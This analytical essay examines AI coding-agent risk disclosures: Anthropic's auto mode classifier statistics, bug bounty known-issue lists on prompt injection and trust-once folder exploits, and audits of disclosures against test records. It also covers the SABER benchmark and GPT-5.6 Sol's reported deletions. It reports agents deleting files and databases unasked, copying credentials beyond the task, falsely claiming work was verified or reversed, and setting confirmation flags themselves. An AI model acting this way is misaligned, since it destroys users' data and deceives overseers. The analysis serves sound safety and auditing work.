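Anthropic argues that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the user would do otherwise. The classifier is a substantial improvement for someone who skips all permission checks, but auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, because it replaces their judgement with a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. Anthropic intended auto mode for people who skip the checks, and for tasks where careful approval takes more time than the added safety is worth.

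Anthropic therefore published much of an acceptance statement. It said how much risk remained, which alternatives it had rejected, and that it excluded use on high-stakes infrastructure. It didn't say who made the decision or what would lead it to reconsider.

The argument was easier to defend while people had to choose auto mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default on several plans, so its users would include some people who had been checking every command. Anthropic now argued that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

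The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for permission prompts is weaker evidence of careless review than it looks. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

The study with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence because it measured what people did with a dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them blocked, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

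| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this study, the classifier alone would have blocked 937 commands. Also requiring the tester's approval through an ordinary permission prompt would have raised that to only 943.

Anthropic commissioned the study to support a change to its own product. The testers may have been less careful because none of their own projects were at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Even if people were four times as careful with their own code, they would stop only about 54% of the commands.

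The classifier's 89% result may be too favourable. A clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated session is probably easier to block than a real overeager action, because the user will have said little that the classifier could mistake for consent. The 89% therefore shouldn't replace the earlier 83% as an estimate of how often auto mode catches overeager actions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm as severe as deleting rows from a production database occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so the tasks in each mode may have differed in risk. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto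 mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic would need to publish the share of sessions flagged in each mode to rule this out.

Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its models against prompt injection. In auto mode, which uses a classifier, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. In bypassPermissions mode, which doesn't use the classifier, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. The test is good evidence that these models resist that set of attacks, but it shows little about how much the classifier helps, because so few attacks succeeded without it.

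Another outside company, Apollo Research, attacked the classifier with synthetic actions inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had used to improve it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate in ordinary use. It gave no new rate of false blocks, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

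There is good evidence that auto mode is safer than the prompts for an average user, but much less evidence that it is safer for a database administrator who reads every command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show how much people differ. Every tester may have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing the danger, or one tester in seven may have been careful enough to catch nearly everything. In the second case, auto mode would be worse than manual review for those careful people, who may be the ones companies trust with live systems.

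People also seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger. Even so, the difference suggests the option of letting the classifier handle routine commands and asking the user only about a few irreversible ones, which the tester study didn't cover.

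Anthropic still advises against using auto mode for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Because auto mode is now the default, users have to know about this advice and change the mode to follow it. The advice is therefore only a warning unless administrators enforce it by disabling auto mode for their organisation.

The scope of the accepted risk has also changed. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it recommended using the feature in isolated environments. The August post on making auto mode the default doesn't repeat that advice. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three plans, although the published data was specific to Claude Code. These may be sound decisions, but each extends the accepted risk to new users or new conditions and so needs its own entry.

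### Lists of known issues

Some makers publish their accepted risks in the rules of a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for instance, Google doesn't reward reports of issues it already knows about. Makers write these rules for researchers, but users can also read them to learn which behaviour the maker doesn't consider a flaw.

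Google's page for Antigravity described two issues when Mindgard examined it in November 2025. Planted instructions could lead the agent to leak data from the user's files. Google wrote that the agent was cautious about sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". Planted instructions could also make the agent run commands if the user let it run them automatically. Google asked for a report if this happened with automatic execution turned off.

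GitHub's list for Copilot is longer. Among other things, GitHub won't pay for reports that Copilot suggested insecure code, that planted text influenced its output, or that the cloud agent read the repository it was assigned to.

| | Google on Antigravity, November 2025 | GitHub on Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Leaks and commands caused by planted instructions | Planted instructions, insecure code, changes the user accepts, the agent's normal access |
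| What would still count as a flaw | Commands that run with automatic execution off | For example, changes that reach a protected branch without the required review |
| Plan | Google said it was working on fixes | GitHub treats much of the listed behaviour as intended |
| How often it happens | Not given | Not given |

GitHub's list shows more clearly which risks GitHub has not accepted, because most of its main items describe a result that GitHub would treat as a vulnerability. A company can test those limits, for example by checking whether the cloud agent can read a secret outside its assigned repository. Google is more candid about the harm, since its list states that nothing prevents the agent from reading sensitive files. Neither list indicates how often an attack works.

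Google's limit on automatic execution mattered almost at once, when Mindgard argued that the known issues didn't cover a flaw it had found that worked with automatic execution off. The flaw let a malicious project plant code that ran every time Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled it. On 25 November, Mindgard noticed that Google had, without telling it, broadened the entry on data leaks to include tool use and leaks "by other means". The new wording could cover almost any leak, which makes it much harder to show that a problem is outside the list. A maker should date such changes and keep the old wording available, so readers can tell whether the maker accepted a risk before or after someone reported it.

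Google did pay a bounty for at least one later report. CyberScoop reports that Pillar Security found a way to run code in Antigravity despite its Secure Mode, and that Google fixed the flaw in February 2026. Along with the exception for automatic execution, this suggests that Google is more willing to accept risks that arise under permissive settings than risks that defeat its strictest controls. This distinction is sensible, and users would benefit if Google stated it plainly.

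### Informing users or blaming them

Critics argue that these statements shift the blame for a weak product onto its users. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* criticizes Google for responding to the risk of data theft with a disclaimer. GitHub writes "Copilot proposes; you decide" and holds that the consequences of an accepted change result from the user's decision. The tester study's findings about approvals cast doubt on this position. The study covered a different product, but Copilot's users are unlikely to be so much more attentive than the people in the study that their approval is a strong safeguard.

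The charge is strongest where the maker could easily have added a control. In February 2026, Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their command-line agents asked users only once whether they trusted a project folder. If someone later changed the project's configuration files, the agent could run programs named in the new version without asking again. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that all three companies decided this was not a bug. Anthropic held that trusting a folder includes trusting its later contents, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI worried that more prompts would cause approval fatigue.

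Mindgard wants the agents to record a fingerprint of these files and ask again only if it changes. It argues that the files rarely change, so there would be few extra prompts. It gives no measurements of this, but a prompt that appears only when the files have changed should cause much less fatigue than one for every command. The coding tool Cursor fixed a similar flaw within 13 days, and Microsoft's VS Code asks for confirmation when the configuration of an outside tool changes. On this evidence, the reasons for rejecting the safeguard seem weak.

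The user's consent is also weaker than the companies imply in their replies. A person who trusts a folder hasn't seen what a new colleague will add to it later. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes research on four coding agents that ask for trust in a single dialog, usually with "yes" as the default. Antigravity's agent didn't work at all unless the user trusted the folder.

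Still, if makers said nothing, users would face the same risks and probably bear the same losses, with less chance to prepare. Rehberger (2025), in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, recommends turning off automatic execution and disabling dangerous tools. Willison recommends giving coding agents only keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Users can take these precautions before a fix exists, but only if they know about the problem.

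*Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, gives a user's unconfirmed account of finding passwords in the agent's output. The user reports stopping the agent, pausing work on the live product and starting to replace the passwords, then asks Google whether this was expected behaviour with approval mode on. With a clear entry on what approval mode covers, users could check this before giving an agent access to their passwords.

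Disclosing an accepted risk is better than silence, but the disclosure can still be unfair to users. If the maker makes users responsible for a risk, it should give them a practical way to control it. For example, it could tell them to "review changes to these three configuration files before you start the agent", provided the product shows the changes. Saying "You trusted the folder" gives users no such control, because they couldn't have inspected files that didn't exist when they trusted it. If the maker could easily show those changes automatically, it should do that before it asks users to accept the risk.

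## Checking each statement against test and release records

A disclosure can describe the right risk but give a miss rate from an older model, or mention a safeguard that the product no longer has. Before publication, someone who didn't write the disclosure should compare every statement in it with two kinds of record. The test record stores the evidence from a test, which consists of the version, settings, number of trials, scoring method and results. The release record shows what the maker shipped, including the model and harness versions, the default settings and any later changes.

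### The procedure

1. Split the text into single claims and sort them. "The sandbox is on by default and stops 95% of dangerous edits" contains two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. Most claims are design facts, measured rates, comparisons, statements that something was not observed, or promises.
2. Link each claim to its evidence. A rate needs a test record, and a comparison needs one for each side. A design fact needs the code or configuration that the maker shipped. "We have not observed this" needs a list of the places where someone looked. A promise needs an owner and a deadline.
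3. Match the test to the release. The version, settings and safeguards in the test record should agree with the release record and with the disclosure's scope line.
4. Recompute every figure from the stored counts.
5. Rerun a sample of the tests, starting with those for the most severe failures.
6. Go through the test results, incident logs and release changes, and look for anything that users need to know but the text leaves out.
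7. Decide whether to publish the text, amend it or hold the release.

It is safest to check design facts in the released product, because the source code may contain features that the release lacks. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether 41 open-source applications and toolkits for running agents ask the user before a destructive tool call. They read the code of all 41, then ran several of them. The results matched the code except in opencode, a coding agent. Its code included a way for a tool to ask the user a question, but release 1.19.5 did not. A disclosure based on the code would have described a safeguard that users of that release didn't have.

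Tested settings can differ from shipped settings for a good reason. OpenAI ran its July 2026 tests of disallowed content without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, because it wanted to measure the model's own behaviour. That is legitimate as long as the disclosure states that the safeguards were off. It is more serious if a safeguard was on during the test but is off by default in the product, because the published rate will then make the product look safer than it is.

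### Vouching and tracing

Financial auditors check accounts in two directions. When they vouch, they pick an entry in the accounts, such as a sale, and look for the invoice and delivery note behind it. This catches sales that never happened. When they trace, they pick a delivery note and look for the matching entry in the accounts, which catches transactions the company left out. Vouching can't find a missing entry because it starts from the entries that exist.

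A reviewer needs to trace each statement in the disclosure to its evidence to catch overstatement, and also to go through the test results and incident logs to find anything the disclosure omits.

The second check, tracing, can catch omissions that vouching misses. In OpenAI's July results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 against known prompt injections in connected services and 0.910 against stronger attacks aimed at search and function calling. OpenAI published both scores in the same table. If a product page quoted only the first, vouching would pass it because the test record supports the number. Tracing from the table to the page would reveal that the lower score was missing.

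Incidents also need to be traced to entries, and one incident may belong in several. The earlier sample warning about undoing changes came from a user's report that an agent falsely claimed to have reversed an edit. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the same user also reported that the agent crashed the system by adding a software library without checking that it would work in the live environment, and that it pushed code before the user had verified it. The sample warning covers neither of these problems, so tracing the report would lead the maker to write entries for them or record why it had not.

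Tracing should start from a complete list. Yao and colleagues used a program to flag tools that looked destructive in 1,000 code repositories. When they listed every tool in 40 of those repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. A maker that traces only the incidents its staff have tagged "safety" may have the same problem. If there are too many untagged reports to read, the maker can read a random sample.

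A disclosure can leave out some incidents, such as duplicates or those involving a fault that the maker has since fixed. But the checker should record a reason for each omission, so that a later reviewer can disagree with it.

### Six claims about a file-editing agent

The agent, its test results and its release record are all invented. The maker is about to release version 3.1.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding | Corrected wording |
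|---|---|---|---|
| Design fact: "The agent can't change files outside the project folder." | Sandbox on by default on Linux and macOS; no sandbox on Windows | True on two of three systems | "On Linux and macOS, a sandbox stops the agent from changing files outside the project folder. On Windows, it can change any file that your account can." |
| Measured rate: "The agent overwrites unsaved work in 2% of edits." | 6 of 300 edits with version 3.0; in a rerun with version 3.1, 11 of 300 | Correct arithmetic, wrong version | "Version 3.1 overwrote unsaved work in 11 of 300 test edits (3.7%; 95% interval 2.1% to 6.4%)." |
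| Measured rate: "In 40 trials, the agent restored the right version of a file 96.4% of the time." | 27 successes, 1 failure and 12 trials that ran out of time | The author left out the 12 unfinished trials | "The agent restored the right version in 27 of 40 trials. It restored the wrong one once and ran out of time in 12." |
| Comparison: "Version 3.1 makes half as many unwanted deletions as version 2.4." | 8 of 400 tasks against 16 of 400, with deletion prompts on only for 3.1; in a rerun of 2.4 with prompts on, 10 of 400 | Unequal settings | "With deletion prompts on, version 3.1 made 8 unwanted deletions in 400 tasks and version 2.4 made 10. The difference may be due to chance." |
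| Not observed: "We have never seen the agent delete a backup." | None of the 1,200 test tasks included a backup | True, but nobody looked | "We have not tested whether the agent deletes backups. Keep them where it can't reach them." |
| Promise: "We will tell users promptly about new risks." | No owner or deadline; the last two notices took 41 and 65 days | Too vague for anyone to show that the maker broke it | "We will publish any confirmed risk of data loss on our security page within 14 days. Our head of product security is responsible." |

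The claim about backups is the most misleading of the six, although it is literally true. A reader would assume the agent had many chances to delete a backup and never did. For any claim like this, the checker should ask how many tests could have produced the failure.

The maker's last two notices took far longer than 14 days, so it should change how it handles reports before it publishes the new deadline.

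Most of these findings require only a correction to the text, but the first may require more. Suppose the head of product security accepted the risk of unwanted edits because she believed the sandbox would confine them to the project folder. The sandbox doesn't do this on Windows, so if the maker only corrects the sentence, it will be disclosing a risk to Windows users that nobody at the company has accepted. The maker should hold the Windows release until she has reconsidered her decision.

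The same reasoning applies to other claims. If the evidence supports a claim for the shipping version, the maker can publish it. If the evidence supports only a narrower claim, the maker should narrow the text to match. If that correction reveals a risk that nobody has accepted, or removes the reason for accepting one, the maker should hold the release.

Changes made after publication need a date. In its July card, OpenAI labelled results from an automated attacker "Added August 3, 2026", so readers can tell that those results weren't in the card at launch.

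The table lets a checker verify only the claims already written. If the maker then went through its support log, it might find that three users had asked the agent to fill in a shared template and that the agent had overwritten the template instead of making a copy. None of the six claims would have led the checker to this failure, so the failure needs a new entry.

### What arithmetic alone can reveal

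Some errors can be found with a calculator, even without the test record. A percentage of a small number of cases can take only certain values. In the invented example, 38 successes in 40 trials would be 95% and 39 would be 97.5%, so 96.4% can't be right. It matches 27 out of 28, which suggests that 12 trials are missing. Researchers have used a similar check, the GRIM test, to find impossible averages in psychology papers.

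In Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode, the full classifier's 17% miss rate matches nine misses out of the 52 overeager actions, but no whole number of misses out of 52 gives the fast filter's 6.6%. Leaving out some of the actions wouldn't explain the mismatch, because no smaller set gives that rate either.

Averaging over repeated runs could explain the 6.6% figure. Seven runs over all 52 actions would produce 364 decisions, and 24 misses in 364 is 6.6%. Seven is the smallest number of runs that can give this rate, though ten runs can't. If Anthropic averaged its results, the 17% may also be an average, in which case "nine misses" is only approximate.

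The mismatch is therefore a reason to ask Anthropic about the table, but it doesn't prove an error. A checker inside the company could find out in minutes whether there is one by opening the test record. Outsiders have to ask how many times Anthropic ran the test and whether both rows of the table used the same runs.

This check can't find errors in the percentages for Anthropic's larger test sets, because with 1,000 cases every percentage with one decimal place is possible. But the classifier's design allows another check. The second stage can only overrule the filter's blocks, so adding it can increase misses and reduce false blocks, but not the reverse. All three pairs of figures in the table are consistent with this.

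### Studies of what tools declare and what they do

Some of the design facts in a disclosure may concern tools that other people wrote. Researchers have compared the declared and actual behaviour of thousands of these tools. Some studied tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and others studied skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task.

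In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li et al., 2026), two reviewers started from the code and looked for security-relevant behaviour that a skill's description didn't cover. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang et al., 2026) mostly started from the documentation and looked for statements that the scripts or other documents contradicted. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) used a language model to check MCP tools in both directions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh et al., 2026) compared the tools that a skill declares with what its files would allow it to do.

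| Study | What they checked | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 4,556 skills that contain code | 428 skills (9.4%) did something relevant to security that the description didn't cover |
| Shi and colleagues | 17,030 MCP tools with descriptions | 1,907 tools (11.2%) |
| Fan and colleagues | 575 skills | 385 skills (67%) had at least one |
| Pandey and colleagues | 770 skills that declare a list of tools | 457 skills (59%) declared less than they could do |

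The rates differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Fan and colleagues included conflicts that are more a nuisance than a danger, such as a document that gives two version numbers for the same library. The lists that Pandey and colleagues examined exist to remove permission prompts. They don't restrict what a skill can do and have no term for access to credentials, so an author could fill in the list correctly and still count among the 59%. The finding is a good reason for makers not to cite such a list as evidence of a skill's limits.

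The 9.4% reported by He and colleagues is the most relevant figure for a risk disclosure. In 212 of the 413 cases that their automated checker also found, the code used a credential and sent it to an outside service, and the description didn't cover this. They separately counted 1,106 skills whose descriptions were only less detailed than the code, such as one that says the skill writes a report but doesn't name the file. They didn't treat these as inconsistent. Disclosures can follow the same rule, so a general statement is acceptable if it covers the behaviour.

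The true rate could be higher than 9.4%, because the reviewers may have missed some undeclared behaviour. Each reviewer went through all 4,556 skills in about nine working days, roughly 500 a day or one a minute. Some skills are short, but one that He and colleagues describe had eight code files and 250 places where the code did something relevant to security.

Shi and colleagues' rate may also be too low. They report that their checker catches 97% of mismatches, based on their hand review of 200 tools it had flagged and 200 it had passed. The checker had missed 5 mismatches among the 200 it passed, or 2.5%. But in the full set it passed 15,123 tools. At the same error rate, it missed about 380 mismatches and caught only about 83% of the total. Because this estimate is based on only five misses, the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 92%. If it is 83%, about 13% of the tools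 have a mismatch.

In their abstract, Shi and colleagues report a headline rate of 9.93%, based on 19,200 pairs of tool descriptions and code. But 2,170 of those tools have no description to compare with the code. Excluding them raises the rate to 11.2%.

Some tools are also labeled as destructive or non-destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools in a random sample had no safety labels. The share was 41.5% in an earlier hand-picked sample, so a maker that tests only well-known tools will probably overestimate how common labels are.

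A tool's label can be irrelevant or wrong. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools, 65.8% of which had the destructive label filled in. But that label means nothing on a tool marked read-only, and only 12.9% of the tools had one that applied. Of the destructive tools that Yao and colleagues' program flagged, about 5% were labeled safe and had no confirmation step of their own. The share rose to at least 10.6% when the researchers added the tools that the program had missed.

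*SkillConsist* (2026) comes closest of these studies to vouching and tracing. It tests an automated checker on 633 skills that people had reviewed, looking for declared behaviour that the code lacks and undeclared behaviour that the code contains. A maker could use such a checker to list suspected mismatches, but a person should confirm them before anyone changes the text. The checker by He and colleagues flagged 487 skills, and the reviewers rejected 74 of those flags. In nearly half of those 74 cases, the description already covered the behaviour in more general terms.

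### Rerunning a sample

Reading code shows what an agent or tool could do. To find out what it does, the checker has to run it.

The checker should do the rerun in a disposable environment, such as a container or virtual machine with no real data or credentials. The checker plants some files that the task requires the agent to change and others that it must not touch, then records a fingerprint of each. The environment must also include the trigger named in the disclosure. To test the sample entry on the 48,218 deleted files, for example, the checker would put a junction in the old test copy, pointing to a second folder of planted files, and ask the agent to rebuild the copy. After each run, the checker checks the files against their fingerprints, discards the environment and starts a fresh one. A second set of runs without the junction would show whether it makes a difference.

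Testers should judge the result from the files, because an agent may report success when it has failed. For example, Yao and colleagues asked agents to delete one note from a list on a small test server, then read the outcome from the server's log.

They also tested a version of the server that refused to delete anything unless the agent set a "confirm" flag. A disclosure might describe this as "requires confirmation". In one experiment, they planted an instruction in the list of notes telling the agent to delete a second note, which the user had not mentioned. The planted text didn't mention the flag, but the tool's own description did. Five models together attempted the unwanted deletion in 169 runs. In 127 of those, the model set the flag itself and the deletion went ahead without confirmation from a person. Someone who only checked that the code contained a confirmation step could have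 accepted the disclosure's claim.

Before relying on a test, the checker should try it on cases with known answers. Yao and colleagues did this with two language models that they used to classify how tools ask for confirmation. They edited 20 real tools so that they knew the right answer, kept 4 unedited ones for comparison and wrote 30 artificial servers. Both models classified every case correctly. Similarly, a checker can add a script that is certain to delete a planted file and confirm that the test reports the deletion.

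Fan and colleagues' experiment is a good example of how to test whether a known defect causes harm. They built 49 tasks that each depended on a part of a skill containing an inconsistency. Each model tried every task three times with the original skill, three times with only that inconsistency repaired, and three times with no skill. A program scored the results. They also wrote a solution to each task to prove it was possible.

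Repairing the skills raised the share of checks passed from 74% to 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 87% to 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models read the skill in nearly every run, but the error reached the final result in 30% of Haiku's runs and 12% of DeepSeek's. The same defect can therefore be a serious risk with one model and a minor one with another, so a rerun has to use the model that the maker ships. Haiku still did worse on 9 of the 49 tasks after the repair. It attempted each task only three times, so some of those differences are probably due to chance, and a single pair of runs would be even less reliable.

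If reruns don't reproduce a disclosed failure, the checker needs to consider how often it should have appeared. Suppose the disclosure gives a failure rate of 17% and 20 reruns produce no failures. If the rate were still 17%, there would be only about a 2% chance of this, so something has probably changed. If the disclosed rate were 3%, there would be a 54% chance of 20 clean runs, and the checker would need 99 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

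The trigger might also have been incomplete, or the agent might never have reached it. Pandey and colleagues found evidence that half of the skills they studied could run shell commands, but when they ran each skill in a sandbox, they recorded a shell command for only about 8%. They ran most skills just once, and a single session exercises little of what a skill can do. One group of skills included a setup script that changes the agent's own settings, but the agent never ran it because the skills' instructions didn't mention it.

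A few clean runs aren't enough to justify deleting an entry. The checker should first look in the logs for proof that the agent met the trigger, for instance by opening the folder that contained the junction. If the agent did meet it, and there were enough runs, the maker can lower the published rate for that version. If the original failure came from a user's report, the maker can write that it could not reproduce the failure, and describe the conditions it tried.

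### Borrowing tests from SABER

A maker doesn't have to write every test itself. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, published 716 tasks that put an agent in a realistic software project inside a container and judge what it does there. The tasks cover three sources of harm:

- In 289 tasks, someone has hidden malicious instructions in the project's files or in the output of a tool.
- In 186 tasks, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose between a safe way to do the job and a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database to make one small change.
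- In 241 tasks, the request seems reasonable, but something in the project, such as a note in a README file, shows that it would be unsafe to carry it out directly.

A program compares the agent's commands with a list of harmful patterns for the task and checks for harmful changes to the project. A language model then checks for harm that the patterns can't describe, such as several steps that are harmless on their own but dangerous together.

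All 13 models had high rates of harmful violations, from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The average rate across the models was 68.3% for tasks with dangerous shortcuts, almost as high as the 70.1% for tasks with planted instructions. It was highest, at 82.5%, for tasks in which the project itself contained a warning.

These rates leave out runs in which the model failed to do the task and did no harm, so that a model doesn't look safe because it is incompetent. For Opus 4.6, that removes 14.5% of the runs. It committed harmful violations in about 46.8% of all runs and justifiably refused in another 7.7%. That leaves 31.0% in which it finished the task safely, which matches the figure Hu and colleagues report.

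SABER can test claims about how an agent behaves in a particular situation, such as "the agent checks for signs that a database is live before it resets it". It can't show how often such situations arise in ordinary work, because Hu and colleagues built a hazard into every task. The 54.7% is therefore not the failure rate a user should expect. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models than those in the study.

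The published SABER results are better evidence about the models than about the products that contain them. Hu and colleagues ran the tasks in their own simple harness, then repeated 100 of them in two others. The average rate of harmful violations stayed between 67.8% and 70.5%, but the share of runs in which the model failed to do the task rose from 11% to more than 20%. None of the three harnesses was a commercial product with its own approval prompts or a classifier such as auto mode's. A maker that wants to cite SABER should run the tasks in the harness it ships, with the default safeguards on.

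The language model can add violations to those the program found but can't remove any, so a harmless command that matches a pattern still counts as a violation. A maker that reruns the test could correct for this by having people read a sample of the flagged runs. The containers use simulated network services and lack the shared permissions and long-running services of a real company, so a good result would be weak evidence about an agent that manages cloud servers.

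### Signed build and test records

All these checks depend on the records being genuine. Someone could edit a test record after the test, or attach one version's results to a different version. Digital signatures make both easier to detect.

The maker computes a hash of the released file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A build record lists this hash and the source code, tools and settings used to build the file. The build system signs the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. SLSA, an open standard for protecting software during its production, describes what a build record should contain. The test system can similarly sign a test record that lists the hash of the tested version, the settings and the results.

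Signed records make it easier to match a test to a release. If the test record and the build record contain the same hash, the maker tested the file it shipped. If the hashes differ, the results belong to another build, even if both builds have the same version number.

A signature proves where a record came from and that it is intact, but not that the test was good. A maker could validly sign the results of ten easy cases, or run a test five times and sign only the best result. The maker can make selective reporting harder by signing the test plan before the first run and logging every run in a register that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. A reader could then see that five runs took place and ask about the other four. Someone who understands the agent, inside or outside the company, still has to judge whether the cases were hard enough.

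The hash also covers only what was in the file. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,830 of the 2,871 skills that rely on outside software have at least one dependency without a fixed version. Such a skill can have a valid signature and still download different code next month. The release record should therefore give the exact version and hash of each dependency.

Models that run on the maker's servers are harder to check. A customer can check the hash of the program on their own computer, but they don't have the files for the model that answers its requests or for a classifier that reviews its actions remotely. The maker can sign a statement identifying the model it is running, but the customer has to trust that the statement is true.

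## A worked case: GPT-5.6 Sol and the deleted files

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026, it disclosed that the model sometimes took destructive actions its users had not asked for. Within about a week, people using Sol in Codex reported losing a live database and, in one case, nearly every file on a computer. The case can therefore show how much OpenAI's warning would have helped someone choosing a permission mode.

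### What OpenAI published before the release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, when only a small group of trusted partners had access to the model. The full card followed on 9 July. OpenAI used the same wording in both to describe Sol's behaviour as a coding agent, so the full card added nothing on that subject from the partners' nearly two weeks of use.

The findings came mainly from deployment simulation, in which Sol wrote the final turn of OpenAI employees' past coding sessions and a monitor graded the result. Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI defines these as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would "strongly object to". Its examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems and uploading credentials to unapproved services. OpenAI saw an increase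 of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol.

The card summarises three incidents from that internal use:

- A user authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. When Sol could not find those names in one of the places where they might have been listed, it chose three other machines without asking. It killed active processes and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some uncommitted work might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.
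- Sol edited a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified, although it had not done the work.
- A remote job could not read its cloud files. Sol searched hidden folders on the user's machine for stored credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it only to keep the job running.

OpenAI attributes this kind of behaviour partly to overeagerness and partly to the model assuming an action is allowed unless the user has clearly prohibited it. It suspects that the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI employees often use. It also found that the effects could be stronger when the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) stressed persistence.

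OpenAI advised users to supervise the agent, especially in long sessions. It also cautioned that the results were more useful for indicating risk inside the company than for measuring safety outside it.

The card's text gives no absolute rate, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 appears only in a chart with no explanatory caption. The counts used to calculate Sol's rate of 0.135% came out in September, too late for anyone deciding in July.

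### The lost files and the lost database

Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, reported that Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog post that cites Gizmodo, OpenAI had invited him to use Sol in Ultra mode, in which it coordinates several sub-agents. An hour and 21 minutes into the session, the agent ran a command that deleted his home folder.

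Soon afterwards, the developer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had deleted his "entire production database". it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he was using full access. Hyrax adds that the database belonged to a side project, and that Sol told him it had mistakenly run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and some empty a database so that each run starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test database.

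Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, names a third developer, Joey Kudish, who said that Sol had deleted files it should not have touched. Vaughan adds that none of the reported deletions happened with Codex's sandbox or approval prompts turned on.

On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained what OpenAI had found in "a handful of reports" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the deletions most commonly happened with full access on, no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to override the HOME variable to define a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

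HOME is an environment variable, a named value that programs can read. It normally contains the path to the user's home folder, where most people keep their personal files. A developer who wants to run a program without touching their real settings can point HOME at an empty temporary folder, then delete that folder. This is safe only if HOME still points to the temporary folder when the deletion runs. In the statement, Sottiaux doesn't explain why HOME pointed to the real home folder. The agent may have changed HOME for a single command and run the clean-up in a separate one, where HOME had its original value.

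Codex's default sandbox would have prevented most of the damage. But it still lets the agent change the project, so the same command could have deleted a project stored inside the home folder.

This explanation fits Shumer's loss but not Lemos's. A mistake over HOME deletes files on a computer, whereas Lemos lost a database, apparently because the agent ran tests against the live copy. The two failures need separate entries because they call for different precautions. Neither backing up a laptop nor removing the agent's login to a live database would protect against both.

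### What a handful of reports can show

"A handful" of reports can't be converted into a rate without the number of sessions. Five reports would be one in 2,000 if people had run Codex with full access 10,000 times that week, but one in 200,000 if they had run it a million times. The number of deletions could be higher than the number of reports, since some users would not have reported their loss or known what caused it. Sottiaux said that the deletions happened "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, but he gave no figure.

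The small number of reports also limits what they show about the cause. If four of five cases involved full access, the 95% interval for the true share would run from 38% to 96%. The mechanism is stronger evidence because a sandbox that blocks writing outside the project also blocks deleting files there.

Some press reports overstated the finding. Sottiaux said "most commonly", but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always". A company that read this might conclude that its users were safe in every other mode, which OpenAI had not claimed.

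### The fixes

Sottiaux also announced that OpenAI was updating "the developer message", guiding more users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards to the harness. He promised a detailed post-mortem within days.

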